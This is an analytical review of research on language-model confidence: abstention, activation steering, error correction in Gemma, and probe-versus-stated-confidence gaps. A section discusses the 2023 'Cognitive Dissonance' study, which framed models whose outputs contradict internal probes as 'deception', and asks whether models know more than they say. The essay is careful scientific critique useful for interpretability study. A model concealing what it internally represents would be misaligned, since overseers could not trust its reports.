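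Wang and colleagues then applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. At high penalties on HLE, this improved the average score of all ten models. They take this as a sign that the models had useful information and failed to act on it. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. Much of the improvement could have come from abstaining more often, even if the stated confidence was uninformative.

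The two studies may be compatible, because one gave the models a threshold, while the other required them to work it out from a penalty, and they may have failed at that step. It is also hard to tell whether confidence affects which questions a model declines when it declines almost none. Wang and colleagues add that a model's decisions might follow an internal probability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Still, a model that says it has an even chance of being right and answers anyway, at a penalty of 10 or more, isn't using its stated confidence sensibly. If confidence does guide abstention, its influence depends heavily on the prompt.

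### Why did the same position matter in one study and not in another?

Steering Gemma at the colon before the answer changed its abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points. But in the study of stated confidence described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues steered the same model at the same position, with up to two and a half times the strength, and its confidence ratings did not change.

The two colons play different roles. In the abstention task, the colon is the last token of the prompt, and Gemma computes its decision directly from the hidden state there. In the rating task, the prompt already contains a fixed answer and more than a hundred tokens of instructions after the colon. Steering at that colon can't change the answer, and it can affect the rating only if later tokens attend to the altered state. The abstention colon is better compared with the final colon of the rating prompt,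 from which Gemma computes its rating. Steering there did change the rating at layers 30 to 35, a range that includes the layer 31 peak for abstention.

The two tasks also differ in what Gemma has read by the colon before the answer. In the abstention task, the four options came before the colon, so Gemma could already compare them. The rating task used open questions from TriviaQA, so there was no answer to assess yet. Accordingly, probes explained more of the variance in stated confidence at the multiple-choice colon (about 39%) than at the open-question colon (about 20%). They explained none at the end of a multiple-choice question, before the options.

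The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show that one quantity controls both behaviours. Researchers could test whether one does by taking a single vector from just after the answer and measuring its effect on ratings and on later abstention for the same questions. Kumaran's experiment with Gemma 4 is a step towards this test.

### Finding and fixing errors

A model that uses its confidence should also be able to reconsider its doubtful answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, Gemma saw each answer and judged whether it was correct (Y or N). In another, it saw the question, the answer and this verdict, and was asked for the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always picked the most likely token, so random variation between attempts can't explain the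 improvement.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs for predicting what Gemma did with the wrong answers. The probes used the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the request for a verdict. The combined predictor includes answer probability and stated confidence. In the last two rows, it also includes how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N.

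| What is predicted | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma rejects its wrong answer | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Gemma changes its wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The changed answer is right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The probe's score of 0.96 shows that the activations at the line break nearly determine Gemma's later verdict. Gemma's stated confidence also predicts the verdict, but much less well. This is consistent with Gemma having an internal assessment that its stated confidence reflects only roughly. However, the probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the verdicts.

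Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Much of this difference could arise because its verdict was in the prompt, even if Gemma made no further use of a hidden estimate. The endorsed errors are more informative because they all had the same verdict. Among them, the probe predicted which answers Gemma would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the other measures combined.

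The paper emphasizes the last row, where only the probe could predict which changed answers would be right. From this, the paper infers that Gemma represents whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. But an AUROC of 0.61 is modest, and a simpler explanation is that the hidden state reflects how well Gemma knows the subject. To address this, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and controlled for the share that were right. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer was correct, from 0.915 to 0.934. However, a starting figure as high as 0.915 suggests that this test included the answers Gemma left unchanged, which are easy to predict, as well as the 856 changed errors in the last row.

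The researchers also gave Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same set of questions. The paper calls this a bias towards its own answers. However, Gemma's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while the supplied answers were mostly to questions it could answer, so it could often reject them by recalling the right answer. The same difference may explain why probes predicted successful corrections much better for supplied answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, than for Gemma's own errors.

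For the causal test, the researchers measured how well Gemma's verdicts separated right from wrong answers using d′, which is 0 when Gemma endorses both equally often and rises as the two rates move apart. Hiding the answer's content reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original layer-30 hidden state at the line break raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the layer-15 state at the answer's last token recovered about 100%. Restoring the states at later tokens within the instructions recovered nothing, even though probes could decode the verdict there.

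Replacing the line break's hidden state with an average had no effect on d′. Doing the same to the last answer token at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. Either token can apparently supply the information Gemma uses for its verdict. As in the rating experiments, the restored state may have carried the identity of the answer, which Gemma could assess afterwards. The patching tested only effects on the Y or N verdict, not whether the line break affects Gemma's ability to correct an error, so only probe results support the claim about correctable errors.

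The main results also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where restoring the line break recovered about 70% of the lost d′. They generalized less well to another task, in which Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another. Probes trained on that task predicted successful corrections there with an AUROC of 0.86, but did no better than guessing on trivia (0.48). Probes trained on trivia reached only 0.55 on the sentence task. If Gemma represents whether it can fix an error, it doesn't seem to use the same direction for both tasks.

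All the interventions on abstention and error detection described here come from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind led by Dharshan Kumaran, and no outside group appears to have repeated them. The test by Wang and colleagues is independent but examined only the models' written output. Gemma's weights are public, so another group could repeat the abstention experiment with a vector from the first-phase prompts.

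## Does a gap between probe and words show that the model knows more than it says?

Trained probes often predict a model's errors better than its stated confidence does. Their success shows that the hidden states contain information about which answers will be wrong. Researchers commonly infer from the gap that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong and fails to say so. But the information in the hidden states might not amount to an estimate that the model has made, and the same gap could appear if the model had no estimate to report.

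### Perpendicular weights

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, describe poorly calibrated stated confidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They prompted Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: to solve a problem, to rate their confidence that they could solve it, or, in a joint prompt, to do both.

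Miao and Ungar trained an accuracy probe on hidden states from the answer-only prompt to predict what share of 50 attempts would be right. They trained a separate rating probe on hidden states from the rating-only prompt to predict the stated confidence. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the rating probe up to 85%. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

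However, two probes with perpendicular weights can still pick up related signals. Suppose two entries of a hidden state, h₁ and h₂, each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8 across questions. If one probe has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the cosine between them is 0, but their outputs are h₁ and h₂, which correlate at 0.8. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, −1.25) have a cosine of 0.62, but their outputs are uncorrelated.

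The correlation between two linear outputs depends on how the entries of the hidden state vary together, which the covariance matrix Σ records:

$$\operatorname{corr}(w_A^\top h,\; w_B^\top h) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure equals the cosine when the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally. Ying and colleagues found that it predicts transfer between truth probes much better than the cosine does. In their simulations, it explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer under every condition, while the cosine explained as little as 1% under some. They point out that hidden states barely vary along thousands of directions, and that noise in the weights along those directions can hide real agreement.

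Neuroimaging researchers met the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two sensors, one that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor's weight is equal in magnitude to the other's, although it records none of the brain signal. The weights act as a filter, so their values depend on the noise they cancel as well as on the signal.

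To find where a signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a pattern, which is the covariance of each entry with the classifier's output. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to Σw. In the example with two correlated entries, the weights are perpendicular, but the patterns are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which have a cosine of 0.98. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* builds its steering directions from average hidden states rather than from probe weights, because the weights did not in general point along the difference between the classes.

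Miao and Ungar also compared directions built from averages. With the rating-only prompt, they subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and did the same for low and high accuracy. The two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. The comparison with 0.04 isn't exact, since the accuracy probe came from a different prompt, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the method.

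Their appendix has better evidence that the signals are only weakly related. From the same hidden states, they extracted ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. Each set explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the quantity that the other set was extracted to predict. In the example with correlated entries, one output would explain 64% of the variance in the other, so this result largely answers the objection to the cosine. The strongest correlation between any combination of directions from one set and any combination from the other was 0.40.

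We still can't tell from a weak relation which signal, if either, is the model's own estimate. Stated confidence could be an accurate report of a poor estimate, while the accuracy probe detects which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong.

### Confidence or the instruction?

With the joint prompt, the cosine between the directions built from averages fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's confidence. But in the joint prompt they print, the rating comes before the solution, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could interfere. The instruction to solve the problem may have changed the hidden states, or the model may have given higher ratings to harder problems under that prompt.

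The steering experiments raise a similar question. Miao and Ungar used eleven versions of the rating prompt, ten of them with an added note, to get a wide range of ratings for each problem. The strongest cautionary note begins "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and tells the model to give ratings below 20 for most problems. Another note describes the model as a capable problem solver. For each problem, Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. They averaged these differences over problems to get the steering vector.

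Adding or subtracting this vector changed the ratings a great deal. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average rating fell from 64.7 to 23.1 when the vector was subtracted at the greatest strength tested, and rose to 99.0 when it was added at the greatest strength tested. A vector built from mathematics problems also changed ratings on trivia, and vectors from base models changed the ratings of their instruction-tuned versions. The added vector was up to three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state, whereas Kumaran and colleagues had used at most 15%.

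Comparing ratings of the same problem controls for difficulty and topic. Miao and Ungar argue that it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the framing produced the different ratings. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to give low numbers instead of low confidence. It would change ratings and transfer to other subjects in either case.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It compared average hidden states for original and modified prompts along six dimensions, including risk. In every model, one shared direction accounted for at least 68% of the variation among the resulting vectors. The paper interprets this direction as a sign that the prompt has been modified. To get a cleaner steering vector, researchers could compare problems that received different ratings under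 the same prompt, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and match the groups for difficulty.

Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each problem, then chose the steering strength that would produce it. For Mistral, this reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.351 to 0.033. But the method would make a model state any rating set as the target. If the targets came from a table of how often other models solve each problem, steering could improve the ratings without revealing anything the model knew.

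### A forecaster with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Sarfati and colleagues attributed the failure to the model's self-report rather than its self-knowledge. Their main test used 302 forecasting questions, with ten attempts at each. They later repeated it with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
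|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecasting model's probe improved only on scale, which training on graded answers tends to correct. Sarfati and colleagues tried three probe designs. One was persistently overconfident, although it ranked forecasts about as well as the best-calibrated design. Both designs used hidden states from the same model, so the good calibration depended on the probe's design and can't simply have been copied from the model.

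Probes that read only the prompt also reached an AUROC of about 0.76, before the model had reasoned or given an answer. At that point a probe may just detect whether the question looks answerable, for instance because a supplied article contains the answer.

The GLM results are better evidence that hidden states contain information missing from the stated numbers, because the probes also ranked forecasts better. Some of that advantage came from cases where the reasoning text already contained a draft answer or a stated probability. Without those cases, the AUROC gain was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that just included zero. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, which rules out memorisation, but the probes could still have used question difficulty.

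The probes had an advantage in mathematics too. Sarfati and colleagues fitted the output signals to labelled answers, but the probe for the original Qwen3-8B still had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best of those signals. For the version trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. Rescaling can't explain these differences, since it leaves the ranking essentially unchanged. The probes must have used information that the output signals lacked, but that information need not have been an estimate the model had made.

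### Arithmetic with a planted error

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models detect errors in the text they are working from. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made versions in which an earlier step had a wrong result, such as a number that was one too high or ten times too large. Later steps carried the error forward. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of five conditions.

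Linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every condition. The best of six signals from the output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave an extreme value, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both extremes. The ordinary versions never expressed doubt in words without being asked.

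Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying. They showed that the probes had not merely memorised the problems. Holding out whole problems from training changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and probes still detected a kind of error they had not been trained on, with an AUROC above 0.91.

But output probabilities are a weak baseline for this task, because they don't measure how much of the signal is in the text itself. In an additional test, a probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer, which depend only on which tokens the text contains, had an AUROC of about 0.91. Much of the signal was therefore in the words and numbers, and a probe could use it even if the model had never checked the arithmetic. Deeper layers added information, and the transfer to new kinds of error suggests that some of this added information concerns inconsistency in general.

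The same probes could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This is only weak evidence against their measuring confidence, because an answer counted as a failure only if the model got the altered problem wrong and the original right. The ordinary model versions solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, so most of the cases not counted as failures were probably wrong answers too. A good confidence measure would give low scores to both groups, so it would also do poorly on this test.

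Having the model redo the altered step cut the probe's alarm rate from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues therefore claim that the error can be decoded from the hidden states, not that it drives the model's answers. They also asked the model for a confidence score rather than whether the earlier step was correct. The gap between probe and words would be more direct if a model said the step was correct while the probe flagged it.

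### Whose knowledge is it?

A radiologist may see a tumour on an X-ray when the patient doesn't know the tumour is there. The evidence was in the patient's body, but the radiologist recognises it by knowing which shadows on thousands of earlier scans turned out to be cancer. Probes are similarly trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong. The GLM probes were trained on 11,835 graded forecasts.

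In the earlier example of 200 questions, the probe output 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones. The model might represent the difference between the two groups without having learned its own success rates on them. The probe learned those rates from the answer key, so they are stored in the probe's weights.

This could explain why the gap is large on some question sets and small on others. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, probes had their clearest advantage over output probability on TruthfulQA, where a probe could learn that popular-sounding answers are often wrong. Probes had little left to add on sets where the models' most confident judgements were right 74% to 83% of the time.

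By 2023 several researchers had already compared the gap to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how often that description fitted two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the most probable answer in each model's output with the answer from a linear probe, and sorted the disagreements by each method's confidence.

They used "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Such cases were common on only one of three question sets, where the probe also made many errors. More often, either the probe or the output had low confidence. Each was also more accurate than the other on some questions, so averaging the two sometimes gave better results than either alone. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1% from the outputs, 88.6% from the probe and 90.5% from the combination.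 If the probe had revealed everything the model knew, adding the outputs should not have helped.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, so that its outputs, like the probe, were trained. Before fine-tuning, the probe was 12.4 percentage points more accurate than the outputs on a set of true and false claims. Afterwards, the outputs were 4.0 points more accurate than the original model's probe. The outputs also overtook the probe on science questions, by 6.9 points, but not on a set of yes–no questions. Much of the probe's lead apparently came from its training.

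### What would support hidden knowledge?

A fair comparison gives the probe and the model's stated confidence the same labelled answers. Fitting a curve to stated confidence corrects its scale, but a model can also learn to state different numbers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on probe scores reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on new trivia questions. The researchers also tried training on each question's actual success rate over repeated attempts. These rates estimated accuracy better than the probe did, but training on them produced a less well-calibrated model. The researchers suggest that the model could learn the probe's scores because its hidden states already contained the relevant information, whereas it could only memorise the rest of the variation in success rates.

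This is evidence that the information was accessible to the model, but the training may have created the ability to judge it. Such training can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a pre-registered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own sampled answers agree was unsuccessful, though a version devised afterwards succeeded.

A probe is less able to exploit question difficulty when it has to rank several answers to the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. It counts knowledge as hidden if a score based on the model's internal states ranks the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. The definition excludes internal scores trained on the facts being tested.

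They asked three models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. They then compared how well a linear probe, the probability of each answer, and P(True) ranked those answers. The probe ranked them better in all three models, by an average relative margin of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

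This is the best evidence for hidden knowledge considered here. A probe trained on other books can't have learned who wrote this one from its training labels. But it could still have learned general cues, such as which kinds of name tend to be right, and P(True) had no comparable training. The right answers that the models never produced came from the dataset, so they may also have differed in style from the answers the models wrote.

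The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which seems to conflict with this result. But that probe used the hidden state just before the final answer, while Gekhman and colleagues showed the model each complete answer. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model can contain a fact without being uncertain about the wrong answer it is writing, because it hasn't compared that answer with the right one.

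A probe on another model's hidden states would be a further control. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did better than probes on another model's. This is the right kind of evidence, though the advantage was only a few hundredths of AUROC.

The most convincing evidence would be behaviour that matches the probe when the model's words do not. Existing results are mixed. In the evidence-removal test by Sarfati and colleagues, the probe's output changed when the written reasoning didn't, but the stated probability changed too, so the model did report the change. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's choices reflected something missing from its stated confidence, but apparently not what a correctness probe detects.

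Researchers could test the inference by choosing pairs of questions on which the model states the same confidence and other models fail equally often, but the probe's scores are very different. They could let the model look up a document before answering, for a small penalty, without mentioning confidence. If the model looked things up more often when the probe's score was low, it would be acting on information that its stated confidence left out. Steering along the probe's direction should then change how often it looks things up.
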